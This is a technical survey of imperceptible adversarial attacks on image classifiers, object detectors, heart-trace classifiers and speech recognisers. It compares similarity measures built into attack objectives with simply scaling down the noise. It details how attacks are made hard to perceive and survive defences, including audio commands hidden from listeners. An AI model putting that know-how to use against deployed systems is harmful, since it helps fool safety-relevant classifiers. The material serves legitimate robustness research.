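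The main tests used adversarially trained networks, with and without four extra defences, such as JPEG compression, that clean the image before it reaches the network. The table gives results for one network on each of two datasets. The average covers the case with no extra defence and the four defences. AdvAD is a recent attack designed to be hard to see.

| Dataset | Attack | Success, no extra defence | Success, average | SSIM | LPIPS |
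|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 |
| CIFAR-100 | AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 |
| CIFAR-100 | DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 99.8% | 78.7% | 0.954 | 0.0206 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvAD | 66.8% | 62.5% | 0.831 | 0.0265 |
| CIFAR-10 | DASH | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.932 | 0.0161 |

DASH clearly beat AdvAD, and it got past the extra defences far more often than Carlini and Wagner's attack. Without those defences, DASH and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded equally often on both networks. In that case, Carlini and Wagner's attack had the higher SSIM on CIFAR-10, even though it minimises Euclidean distance and DASH trains on SSIM. DASH had the better LPIPS. The pattern was the same on the other two CIFAR-10 networks, where the two attacks' success rates were within half a point of each other. On ImageNet,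 Carlini and Wagner's attack had an SSIM of 0.978 and an average success rate of 85%, compared with 0.965 and 97% for DASH.

Once the model is wrong, Carlini and Wagner's fooling loss drops to zero, so their attack can use its remaining steps to reduce the noise. The loss in DASH keeps rewarding lower confidence in the correct label, which adds noise but makes the image more likely to still fool the model after JPEG compression. The supplement to *DASH* reports that training accordingly shifted weight away from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had the largest weight at the start.

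A test with different numbers of stages shows the same trade-off. One stage gave an SSIM of 0.985 and an average success rate of 52%. Two stages gave 0.946 and 99.5%, and five gave 0.929 and almost 100%. Most of the gain in success came from the second stage, and later stages mainly added noise.

The choice of similarity measure made little difference. When Nafi and colleagues replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the objective, average success stayed at 99.8% and SSIM fell from 0.944 to 0.923. LPIPS also got slightly worse, rising from 0.0139 to 0.0155, even though the attack was now minimising it. This is probably because LPIPS values in these tests were about 0.015, while values of 1 − SSIM were about 0.06, so with a similar weight the LPIPS term has less influence on the objective. Weights that DASH had learned on one network also worked on the others, with average success changing by no more than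 about 3 points and SSIM by less than 0.02. This suggests that what DASH learns depends little on the particular network.

### Stopping at a similarity threshold

The attack on object detectors by Pham and colleagues adds a multiple of the detector's loss gradient to the image at each iteration, but only inside the boxes where the detector still finds objects. It then computes 1 − NCC between the altered and original images and stops if this has reached a threshold. It can also stop at a chosen success rate or when no boxes are left.

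The attack does not use NCC to compute its steps, so it produces the same sequence of images at every threshold. The threshold only determines which image the attack returns, and with a stricter threshold, it returns an earlier one. Replacing NCC with SSIM would change only the stopping point. If the gradient stayed constant inside fixed boxes, all the images would lie on a straight line from the original, and the stopping rule would have the same effect as scaling the noise.

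A similarity term in the loss would change the sequence of perturbations, because each step would then depend on the noise so far. In the two-pixel example from the section on scaling, an attack that follows the model's gradient moves through (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on to (5, 5). No stopping threshold can make it return (9, 1), the least visible perturbation that works. A stopping rule can also end the attack before the model is wrong.

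Pham and colleagues settled on 120 iterations for attacking YOLOv8, an object detector, because the loss had levelled off by then on the images they examined. The number needed to make the detector miss every object varied widely between images. At a confidence threshold of 0.50, it took 90 iterations for a picture whose bounding boxes did not overlap and about 580 for one where an orange lay inside a person's box. Pham and colleagues name overlapping boxes as a weakness of the method.

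Larger models needed more noise. On a single photograph of a bear, the correlation between the original and the attacked image fell from 0.9996 for the smallest YOLOv8 model, through 0.9962, 0.9925 and 0.9580, to 0.9436 for the largest. Small drops in correlation can mean much more noise. In an image whose pixels have a standard deviation of 60, noise unrelated to the picture would have a typical size of about 1.7 levels at 0.9996 and 21 levels at 0.9436. The noise inside the boxes is stronger than these estimates, because the attack doesn't change the rest of the picture. Pham and colleagues note that people could see the noise more easily in the images for the largest models.

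A distortion limit of 10% was enough for a success rate above 80% across a set of images, and looser limits added little. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to noise of about 29 levels. Noise made for a given detector cut that detector's mean average precision, the standard accuracy score, from between 23 and 40 to 0.3 or less on the COCO dataset. Noise made for the largest YOLOv8 model also transferred well, cutting the score of the second-smallest from 33.3 to 2.9 and that of Swin-T, a detector with a different design, from 32.5 to 8.6. These scores reflect how well the detector's gradient guides the noise, and the correlation threshold played no part in shaping it.

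*TrISec* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) uses correlation and SSIM during the attack, but only to reduce the size of the noise. It attacks a network that recognises German traffic signs. Whenever the correlation is below 0.95, the attack multiplies the noise by one minus the correlation, and whenever SSIM is below 0.99, it multiplies the noise by one minus SSIM. It then continues optimising from the reduced noise. The next gradient is computed at a different point, so the rule can change the final pattern indirectly, as PGD's projection can. But the rule is a form of scaling, because it shrinks every pixel's noise by the same factor.

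The size of the factor is also odd, because an image with an SSIM of 0.98, just short of the limit, keeps only 2% of its noise, while one with an SSIM of 0.29 keeps 71%. The attack nevertheless made the network classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit sign with about 95% confidence, at an SSIM of about 0.999. Plain scaling also did well on the same network, where FGSM noise still worked at a hundredth of its original strength. Khalid and colleagues found that after 25,000 iterations the correlation for one image had passed 0.95 while the noise was still visible, and concluded that an attacker should check more than one measure.

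Hameed and György tested what they call SSIM filtering on PGD. An ordinary 20-step PGD attack returns its last image. With filtering, it returns the image with the highest SSIM among those of the 20 that fool the model. When they required an SSIM of at least 0.8, filtering raised the success rate by about 6 to 11 points on all the defended CIFAR-10 networks. Filtering needs no SSIM gradient and no weight for an SSIM term, so any claimed benefit of adding SSIM to the objective should be measured against it.

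### The gradient of a correlation term

Putting NCC in the loss requires its gradient, which has a simple form. Let u be the original image's deviations from its mean and v the altered image's, so that NCC = uᵀv/(‖u‖‖v‖). The derivative of the top with respect to v is u, and the derivative of ‖v‖ is v/‖v‖. The quotient rule then gives

$$\nabla_{x'}(1-\text{NCC})=\frac{1}{\|v\|}\left(\text{NCC}\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right)$$

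Subtracting the mean adds nothing further, because the entries of u and of v already sum to zero.

For the four-pixel patch (100, 120, 140, 160) and the zigzag change, u is (−30, −10, 10, 30), v is (−20, −20, 20, 20) and NCC is 0.894. The gradient of 1 − NCC is about (0.0056, −0.0056, 0.0056, −0.0056). It has the same signs as the zigzag, so a step that lowers 1 − NCC moves each pixel back towards its original value. The gradient is zero after a uniform shift or a change of contrast, neither of which affects NCC.

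For faint noise, the term's gradient is approximately δ⊥/‖u‖², where δ⊥ is the part of the noise that is neither a shift nor a change of contrast. If an attacker added this term to the attack of Pham and colleagues, each step would add the detector's gradient and remove a fixed fraction of δ⊥. If that fraction were 5%, a change to a pixel would fade to about 5% of its original size after 60 iterations. Under the stopping rule, the pixel keeps the whole change. Noise that mattered only early in the attack would disappear, and the final pattern would follow the most recent gradients. How much this would help depends on how much the detector's gradient changes direction during the attack. If its direction stayed the same, the fading would leave the pattern unchanged, apart from a drift towards brightness and contrast changes, which the term does not penalise.

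The term also brings back the problem of choosing a weight. As the noise grows, the term removes more of it at each step, until the amount removed balances what the detector's gradient adds. If the noise levels off before the detector misses the objects, the attack fails however long it runs. The image that took 580 iterations would be especially at risk. The weight also has to suit the image size. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with a standard deviation of 60 has a ‖u‖² of about 540 million, so noise of 8 levels gives a gradient of only about 0.000000015 per pixel value, and a weight that works for SSIM would not carry over.

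### Correlation in the loss

Few published attacks include the correlation between the original and altered inputs in their loss. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) includes correlation in an attack objective, but uses the correlation between different input features, such as two columns in a table of measurements. The attack tries several changes to each feature, computes how much each would disturb the correlations between features and the distribution of values, and picks the one with the lowest combined disturbance. This keeps the altered data statistically plausible, which is a different goal from making an altered input resemble its original. The attack also does not follow a gradient of the correlation.

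The closest match is *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which attacks classifiers of time series such as sensor readings. It modifies SWAP, an existing attack that pushes the model towards its second most likely label. The change adds the logarithm of one plus the cosine similarity between the original and altered series to SWAP's objective, weighted to reward high similarity. Cosine similarity equals NCC when both series average zero.

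The term had almost no effect. Across 128 datasets and five networks, success rates with and without it differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the average Euclidean distance was less than 1% larger with it. On the InceptionTime network, for example, both versions of the attack succeeded 73.6% of the time, with distances of 1.060 without the term and 1.064 with it. Li and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the weight badly.

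The gradient makes that plausible, because the cosine's slope is close to zero near the original series and the logarithm cuts it to about a fifth, so a modest weight has almost no effect. A larger weight should act much like a penalty on the squared Euclidean norm, which they also tested. On InceptionTime, that penalty lowered the distance to 0.935 with almost no loss of success, but on another network, MACNN, it cut the success rate from 58% to 40%. Their best results came from a term that discourages slow, low-frequency changes to the series, which lowered the distance on InceptionTime to 0.740 and raised the success rate slightly, to 73.8%.

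## Which other measures have been built in, for images, heart traces and sound?

A similarity term can change an attack's noise only if it ranks perturbations differently from the attack's existing size limit. Correlation over a whole input barely does this, because for faint noise it works much like the squared Euclidean norm. Other researchers have looked for measures that penalise some large changes only lightly, so that the optimiser can put its noise there. For images, they have tried measures based on colour, the inner features of neural networks and spatial frequency. Heart traces and speech need their own measures, because people read a trace or hear a sound differently from how they look at a picture.

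### Colour difference

Some large pixel changes produce only a small colour difference under CIEDE2000. For a mid-grey pixel with the values (128, 128, 128), raising only green by 10 levels gives a difference of about 8.2, raising only blue gives about 5.5, and raising all three values gives about 3.7, because the pixel stays grey. All three changes are the same size in the L∞ norm, and the last is the largest in the Euclidean norm. CIEDE2000 also divides a difference in colourfulness by 1 + 0.045C, where C is the average colourfulness of the two pixels, so the same difference counts for about a quarter as much on a vivid colour with C = 60 as it does on grey.

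Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) built this measure into two attacks in *Towards Large Yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations With Perceptual Color Distance*. PerC-C&W keeps Carlini and Wagner's weighted sum but replaces the Euclidean distance with the colour difference. Zhao and colleagues report that it makes larger changes to the red, green and blue values without losing strength, and that both attacks are more robust and transfer better to other models than attacks that minimise a pixel norm.

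PerC-C&W still needs a weight to combine its two goals. PerC-AL (for "alternating loss") avoids this by pursuing one goal at each iteration. If the model's answer is still right, the attack takes a step along the gradient of the classification loss, and if it is wrong, the attack takes a step that lowers the colour difference. Each kind of step has its own preset length, so the relative size of the two gradients doesn't matter. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) ran PerC-AL as a baseline, shrinking the classification step from 1 to 0.01 over the run and the colour step from 0.5 to 0.05. This lets the image settle close to the boundary between right and wrong answers.

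Alternating can change the direction of the noise, which scaling cannot. In the two-pixel example from the section on scaling, the model gives a wrong answer once the two changes add up to 10. The visibility is δ₁² + 9δ₂². Steps along the model's gradient reach (5, 5), with a visibility of 250. The visibility gradient there is proportional to (5, 45), so a step of length 1 against it leads to about (4.9, 4.0). This makes the model right again, and a step along its gradient returns to the boundary at about (5.4, 4.6), with a visibility of 217. Further rounds continue towards (9, 1), the least visible perturbation that makes the model wrong.

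The colour measure lets PerC-AL make large changes to individual pixel values. In tests by Luo and colleagues on ImageNet, its largest change to any pixel value was 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 31 levels, compared with about 10 levels for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were about 46 and 15. A limit of 16 levels would have ruled out PerC-AL's changes on both datasets.

Some of those large changes may have been poorly chosen, because PerC-AL's code contained a mistake. Rony and colleagues compared PerC-AL with their own attack, ALMA, set to minimise the same colour difference. After 1,000 iterations, PerC-AL's median difference was 2.72 on CIFAR-10 and 3.42 on ImageNet, while ALMA's was 0.78 and 0.63. (The rule that a difference below 1 is imperceptible is for a single pair of colours, so it does not apply to these scores, which accumulate over a whole image.) The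 researchers investigated the gap and found that PerC-AL's implementation of CIEDE2000 gave wrong values and wrong gradients, which they confirmed by running both attacks' implementations on the test values published with the formula.

The mistake didn't affect PerC-AL's success rate, which was 100% on CIFAR-10, because the classification steps don't use the formula. But it made the colour steps follow a wrong gradient. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains, since ALMA also differs in design. Rony and colleagues ran a baseline that used a plain weighted sum with the colour difference in it. It reached 0.93 and 1.39, so minimising CIEDE2000 is a sound idea. But any comparison that used the released PerC-AL code is affected by the mistake, and its results probably understate what a colour term can do.

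*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses a simpler colour measure. It skips CIEDE2000's corrections and constructs the perturbation directly in CIELAB with plain Euclidean distance, so the colour term adds little computation. It combines this with a method that protects smoothly textured regions, which makes sense because a colour formula ignores neighbouring pixels. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that colour distance helped methods that already took account of structure.

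### Features of a neural network

A slightly shifted image can look like the original but be far from it under a pixel norm. LPIPS compares features inside a neural network, which change much less, so a limit on LPIPS allows small movements and some colour changes that a tight pixel norm rules out.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used this limit in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Their Lagrangian attack adds a penalty only when LPIPS exceeds the limit. Their version of LPIPS leaves out the weights trained on human judgements and takes the square root of the sum, so its scores cannot be compared with scores from the usual formula. When the network under attack also supplies the features, the attack has to change the network's answer while keeping its inner features nearly fixed.

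On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the LPIPS attack was much stronger than five older attacks, even though its limit was set so that viewers would notice its changes about as often as theirs. A ResNet-50 trained on Euclidean PGD noise kept an accuracy of 41.0% against a Euclidean attack, 22.8% against a spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly, and 0.5% against the LPIPS attack. Nearly all the images that were vulnerable to the Euclidean or spatial attack were also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack.

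The Lagrangian attack misses many perturbations well inside its LPIPS limit, so accuracy measured against it may be too high. Rony and colleagues searched for the smallest limit at which the attack still worked on each image. The median was 0.054 on CIFAR-10 and 0.058 on ImageNet, while ALMA reached 0.006 and 0.011 when it minimised LPIPS for 1,000 iterations.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* also uses the LPIPS limit in training, where the faster version of the Lagrangian attack searches for the worst perturbation within that limit instead of a pixel norm. If the network being trained also supplies the features, the measure changes as the weights do. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this does no harm even early in training, because an untrained network's features matched viewers' judgements better than Euclidean distance did.

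The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100. The column "all five" includes only images that a model classified correctly under each of the five older attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | Euclidean | Spatial | Recolouring | JPEG | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
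| Euclidean noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 56.6% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 55.9% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Training on a norm protects best against that norm and leaves models much more vulnerable to other attacks. The LPIPS-trained models were not trained on any of the five attacks, but the better of them resisted all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative. On CIFAR-10, where the set had four older attacks, LPIPS training reached 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for training on all four attacks and using whichever was worst at each step.

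Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that different kinds of perturbation lie at very different Euclidean and L∞ distances from the original even when they are about equally visible, so a norm limit covering them all would have to be very large. Under LPIPS their distances are similar, and one moderate limit covers them. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.1% to 72.6%, and the models still had almost no robustness to the full LPIPS attack, although they had trained on a faster version of it.

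### Frequency

An image's low frequencies hold its broad shapes and gradual shading, and its high frequencies hold edges and grain. Luo and colleagues start from the view that people notice changes to the low frequencies more easily. Their attack, SSAH, therefore penalises only those changes. It uses the Haar wavelet, a transform that splits each block of 2 × 2 pixels into its average and three kinds of difference. Let φ(x) be the image rebuilt from the averages alone, so that every pixel takes the average value of its block. The penalty is

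$$D_{\text{lf}}(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1$$

SSAH minimises 0.1 times this penalty plus a fooling loss.

If the four-pixel patch is arranged as a 2 × 2 block, the uniform shift of 10 levels changes every pixel's block average by 10 and gets a penalty of 40. The zigzag (10, −10, 10, −10) adds up to zero, so its penalty is zero, and the same would be true of a zigzag of 50 levels. SSIM does the reverse, penalising the zigzag far more than the shift. The penalty is zero for any noise that cancels within each block, and such noise makes up three-quarters of the independent ways to change an image.

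Because φ is linear, φ(x) − φ(x′) depends only on the noise, so the same noise gets the same penalty over a sky as over a hedge. Luo and colleagues want to hide the noise in edges and complex textures, and the noise they plot does gather there after the penalty is added. The penalty can't account for that location, so the fooling loss must, probably because fine-grained noise changes the network's features most where the picture already has fine detail.

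That loss needs no class labels, unlike the ones in earlier sections. It compares the network's feature vector for the altered image with those of a batch of unaltered images. The attack lowers the altered image's cosine similarity to its own original and raises its similarity to the least similar image in the batch. A weighting scheme slows each change as it nears its target.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. SSA is the same attack without the low-frequency penalty. FID (Fréchet Inception distance) measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals in a neural network's features, and lower is better.

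| Attack | Success | Largest change (0 to 1) | Low-frequency change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.3% | 0.04 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 0.12 | 1.59 | 11.56 |
| SSA | 98.6% | 0.01 | 1.05 | 4.63 |
| SSAH | 98.0% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

Most of SSAH's lead over PerC-AL on FID comes from the fooling loss, since SSA already reaches 4.63 without any frequency term. FID also uses network features, so it may favour an attack that works on features. The frequency penalty's clearest effect is on the low-frequency change, which it minimises. That change falls from 1.05 to 0.06. These figures are probably squared distances, because the same column gives 17.4 for PGD with a budget of 8 levels, and noise within that budget on a 224 × 224 image can't exceed a Euclidean distance of 12.2. Taking square roots, the change falls by a factor of about four rather than 17.

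The comparison also disadvantages Carlini and Wagner's attack. Luo and colleagues fixed its weight c at 0.1 instead of searching for the best value for each image, and they required a confidence margin of 40, which makes the attack keep adding noise after the model is already wrong.

PerC-AL did worst on defended networks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with feature scattering was 89.98% accurate on unaltered images, 89.80% under PerC-AL and 60.43% under SSAH. Luo and colleagues capped every attack in this test at 8 levels per pixel value, which rules out the large changes that a colour measure is meant to allow. In the tests by Rony and colleagues, PerC-AL fooled all three CIFAR-10 networks on every image, including two networks that had gone through adversarial training. The cap, or the settings used with it, is therefore a more likely cause of the poor result than a weakness in the colour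 measure. With the same cap, PerC-AL's images fooled three commercial image-recognition services 15% to 19% of the time, compared with 19% to 38% for SSAH's.

IFAP, an attack Yoshida and Okuda published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025, matches the noise to each picture's spectrum instead of banning the same band of frequencies for every picture. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the attack computes noise from the model's gradients and uses the discrete cosine transform to write it as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. It then shapes the noise to an envelope derived from the picture's spectrum. If one frequency is ten times as strong as another in the picture, the noise can be about ten times as strong at that frequency too.

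Most photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so IFAP permits the gradual changes that SSAH penalises and limits the fine checkerboard noise that SSAH leaves free. A pixel norm measures only size, so it would treat both kinds alike. Unlike SSAH's limit, IFAP's depends on the picture. However, if the envelope describes the whole picture at once, it doesn't record where the detail is. A photograph that is half sky and half hedge has plenty of fine detail in its overall spectrum, so the envelope would allow hedge-like grain in the sky.

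Doshisha University reports that IFAP beat existing attacks on structural and textural similarity, fooled a wide range of networks, and survived JPEG compression and blurring better, but gives no figures. JPEG mostly discards fine detail, so IFAP's resistance to compression is plausible, and SSAH's noise may be easier to remove. The tests included a new measure, the cosine similarity between the spectrum of the noise and that of the picture. An attack that shapes its noise to the picture's spectrum should score well on this measure, and because cosine similarity ignores size, doubling the noise would not change the score.

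### Limits inside an image generator

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say that attacks such as PerC-AL and SSAH achieve superior imperceptibility and survive image-processing defences, but that they need a lot of optimisation and often depend on specific knowledge of the image's content or spectrum. Instead of a hand-written measure, they use an image generator, a model that has learned what pictures look like, to produce the altered image.

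Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction random noise must move to become an image. The attack encodes a camera frame into a compact code, runs the flow backwards to find the corresponding noise, and adds one perturbation to that noise and another to the predicted direction. It then generates the altered frame in a single step. The attack optimizes both perturbations with repeated gradient updates to disturb the features of the driving model's Transformer, which processes the scene, giving most weight to the road.

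The attack limits the two perturbations and keeps the spread of values in the compact code close to the original's. It does not limit how much any pixel may change, so it can alter an object's texture or shading even if many pixels change strongly. The guarantee is therefore indirect, because whether the change is hard to see depends on how the generator's output responds to a small change in its input.

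### Heart traces

Doctors read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as a line, and a small change to a line is easier to see than the same change to shades of grey. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, illustrate this by drawing the same two rows of numbers as lines and as shades of grey. They also found that an attack with a Euclidean penalty covered heart traces with small consecutive peaks, which are almost impossible in a real heartbeat.

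They considered dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two curves to find their best match and ranks curves more as people do. Its differentiable version took about 250 times as long per step as the Euclidean norm. They chose a simpler measure, the variance of the jumps between neighbouring points of the perturbation:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta)=\operatorname{var}(\delta_i-\delta_{i-1})$$

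The squared Euclidean norm is 14 for the ramp perturbation (0, 1, 2, 3) and 4 for the zigzag (1, −1, 1, −1), so a Euclidean penalty is lower for the zigzag. The smoothness penalty is the variance of the jumps between neighbouring values. The ramp's jumps are all 1, so its smoothness penalty is 0, while the zigzag's is about 3.6. Chen and colleagues say that a penalty of zero means that the perturbation is a constant shift, but the penalty is also zero for a steady drift of any size.

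The measure penalises slow waves less than fast ones of the same height. The recordings have 300 samples per second, so a wave that repeats 50 times a second gets about 2,280 times the penalty of an equally tall wave that repeats once a second. For the same penalty, the slow wave can be about 48 times as tall. A limit on the size of each sample would allow both waves the same height.

The attack minimises this penalty plus a weight c times Carlini and Wagner's fooling loss. It has no range to clip the values to, because a voltage trace has no fixed limits like black and white in an image. It keeps the altered trace's mean at zero and its variance at one, so that the network's normalisation step can't remove the perturbation.

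Chen and colleagues attacked a 34-layer network that sorts heart traces of about 30 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat), other rhythms and noise. Each attack aimed for a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Attacks using the smoothness penalty succeeded on 99.9% of attempts, and those using the Euclidean penalty succeeded on 95% or more for every pair of labels.

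They then showed 57 online participants an original trace and two altered versions. Each pair of measures had 600 comparisons, with five votes on each. Most voters judged the smoothness version closer to the original than the Euclidean version in 81% of comparisons, and closer than a mixture of both penalties in 60%. This is direct evidence that the choice of measure matters, although participants compared the traces side by side, which makes differences easier to see.

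A test with three cardiologists is less informative about the measure, because they gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, including the traces from the Euclidean attack. Diagnosis depends on the intervals between peaks, and most of the noise fell in the valleys. The cardiologists attributed the noise to the instrument, so the test does not show that the changes were invisible.

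A variant of the attack assumes an attacker who injects the perturbation by electromagnetic interference while the machine is recording. The attacker would not know when the recording began, so the optimisation averages over random shifts in time. It also sets a minimum as well as a maximum distance from the original, because a very faint perturbation would work only on the trace it came from. In simulation, perturbations made from one trace worked on other traces of the same type at least 97% of the time. ECG machines filter out anything slower than 0.05 cycles per second, so the variant removes such components from its noise, including the slow drift that the smoothness measure does not penalise.

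Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, take nearly the opposite view of what people notice. They point out that FGSM changes every point by the same amount and so produces square waves, and argue that these sudden shifts in level are easy to see while rapid oscillation is not. Their attack, SFAttack, also tries to leave most of the series nearly unchanged.

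The attack first finds a shapelet for each class, the short stretch that best separates that class from the others. At each step it scales the gradient within the shapelet to length 1 and the gradient elsewhere to length 0.1. It then uses the discrete cosine transform to remove the lowest frequencies from the noise, and rescales the noise to restore its Euclidean size. It shapes the noise this way at every step instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

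Concentrating the noise in the shapelet raises the loss less than using noise of the same length along the full gradient. Suppose the gradient has length 3 inside the shapelet and 4 outside it. Noise of length 1 along the full gradient raises the loss by about 5, while noise of the same length with SFAttack's weighting, before any filtering, raises it by about 3.4. If the gradient instead has length 4 inside and 3 outside, the weighted noise raises the loss by 4.3. Gu and colleagues argue that noise in the shapelet is more effective than equal noise elsewhere, but to a first approximation this holds only when the gradient is larger in the shapelet.

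They report success rates comparable to those of the best existing attacks with about 17.4% less noise, measured by the Euclidean norm. That norm doesn't reflect where the noise falls or how fast it oscillates, so the result is weak evidence for the claim about what people see. Chen and colleagues tested their claim on viewers, so theirs is the stronger of the two for heart traces. The answer may differ for other signals, because jitter stands out on a smooth heartbeat but could disappear in noisy sensor readings, where a shift in level would be more obvious.

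### Sound

For sound, the allowed perturbation can depend on the signal, because a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time. Music compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard detail that listeners would not hear. For each short frame of a recording and each frequency, a masking model gives a threshold in decibels below which an added sound should be inaudible.

If the threshold is 45 decibels under a loud vowel and 5 decibels in the pause after it, the 40-decibel difference means the noise can have 100 times the amplitude under the vowel. A limit on the size of each sample is the same in both places, so if it is strict enough for the pause, it allows only about a hundredth of the amplitude that the threshold permits under the vowel.

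Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used such thresholds to hide commands from listeners while the speech recogniser Kaldi transcribed them. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold into the loss:

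$$\ell(x+\delta)+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{average}\,\max\big(0,\;p_\delta-\theta_x\big)$$

Here ℓ is low when the recogniser outputs the attacker's sentence, p_δ and θ_x are the noise level and the original's masking threshold at a given time and frequency, and the average runs over all times and frequencies. If the threshold is 45 decibels, noise of 46 decibels adds a penalty of 1 before averaging, and noise of 44 adds none. The penalty has the same form as the one in the LPIPS attack, which also penalises only the excess over a limit, but here each time and frequency has its own limit.

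The attack first ignores masking and finds a perturbation that produces the chosen sentence within an ordinary limit on how much each audio sample can change. It then starts from that perturbation and minimises the sum above, raising α while the recogniser still outputs the sentence and lowering it when the attack fails. Starting there helps because this penalty, like 1 − SSIM, has zero slope at the original recording.

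Listening tests support both attacks, but they measured different things. Schönherr and colleagues found that listeners did not hear the hidden commands and understood the original speech as well as before. Someone could do both and still notice some noise. Qin and colleagues tested whether listeners could tell altered recordings from originals, which is closer to testing imperceptibility. They concluded that their examples were effectively imperceptible while the recogniser still produced the chosen sentence every time.

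## At equal success, is a built-in term less visible than scaling down?

An attacker can always make noise fainter by lowering the budget, so a built-in term is worth having only if it gives less visible noise at the same success rate. The best evidence, from transfer attacks, suggests that a built-in penalty usually beats a smaller budget, often by a modest margin, and that an attacker gains more by switching to a stronger attack and lowering its budget. However, the penalty in those tests acts on the size of pixel changes, and there are few tests of SSIM terms at equal success.

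### A weak attack looks clean at a fixed budget

Most comparisons run every attack at the same budget and then score the images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, 2023) did this for 23 transfer attacks and PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16 levels. Almost all the transfer attacks scored worse than PGD on five measures, including SSIM and LPIPS. The researchers concluded that transfer attacks sacrifice imperceptibility to work on unseen models.

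But PGD also succeeded less often than most of the others, with an average success rate of 54% on four undefended networks, compared with 76% for an attack called DI. Lowering DI's budget would reduce both its success and its visibility, but a comparison at one budget doesn't test this.

Zhao and colleagues also ran every attack at 8 levels, which allows a rough comparison at matched success. The table shows success averaged over the four networks. DI computes its gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image, TI uses shifted copies, MI adds up the gradients from earlier steps (momentum), and FIA disrupts the inner features that matter most to the network's decision.

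| Attack | Budget (levels) | Success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16 | 54.3% | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| TI | 8 | 57.8% | 0.864 | 0.063 | 29.3 |
| MI | 16 | 62.8% | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| DI | 8 | 62.8% | 0.864 | 0.062 | 35.8 |
| FIA | 8 | 63.1% | 0.833 | 0.086 | 85.8 |

DI at 8 levels succeeds exactly as often as MI at 16 and has about a fifth of the LPIPS distance. TI at 8 levels beats PGD at 16 on average success and on all five measures. When both use 16 levels, TI scores much worse than PGD on FID and slightly worse on the other four. So Zhao and colleagues' own results count against their conclusion, at least for these attacks.

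The reversal does not always hold. FIA at 8 levels has a far worse FID than PGD at 16, even though its SSIM and LPIPS are much better. Scaling down MI's noise helps little. MI's average success is 46.0% at 8 levels and 62.8% at 16, so it would need about 12 levels to match PGD's 54.3%. At that level, its interpolated LPIPS is roughly 0.19, slightly worse than PGD's 0.175.

One matched pair is not enough either, because the success curves of two attacks can cross. CDA, which trains a generator network to produce the noise, averages 94.6% success at 16 levels, compared with 76.2% for DI. At 8 levels, CDA drops to 41.3% and DI only to 62.8%. DI is therefore the better choice for an attacker who needs 60% success, but it can't reach 90% within 16 levels. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on models whose weights the attacker can't see, similarly reports that FIA and some other attacks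 on a network's features need a larger budget to be effective. A fair comparison therefore tests each attack at a range of budgets and plots success against visibility.

The choice of a single budget is also partly convention. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that recent work has moved from 16 levels to 8 or even 4, because 16 has become relatively easy for strong attacks. In medical imaging, success can be almost the same at every budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested seven attacks at five budgets on four sets of medical images. Raising the budget 16-fold increased transfer success on convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%, while image quality fell considerably. In such cases, scaling down the noise barely reduces success, so a built-in term would have to be very good to be worth adding.

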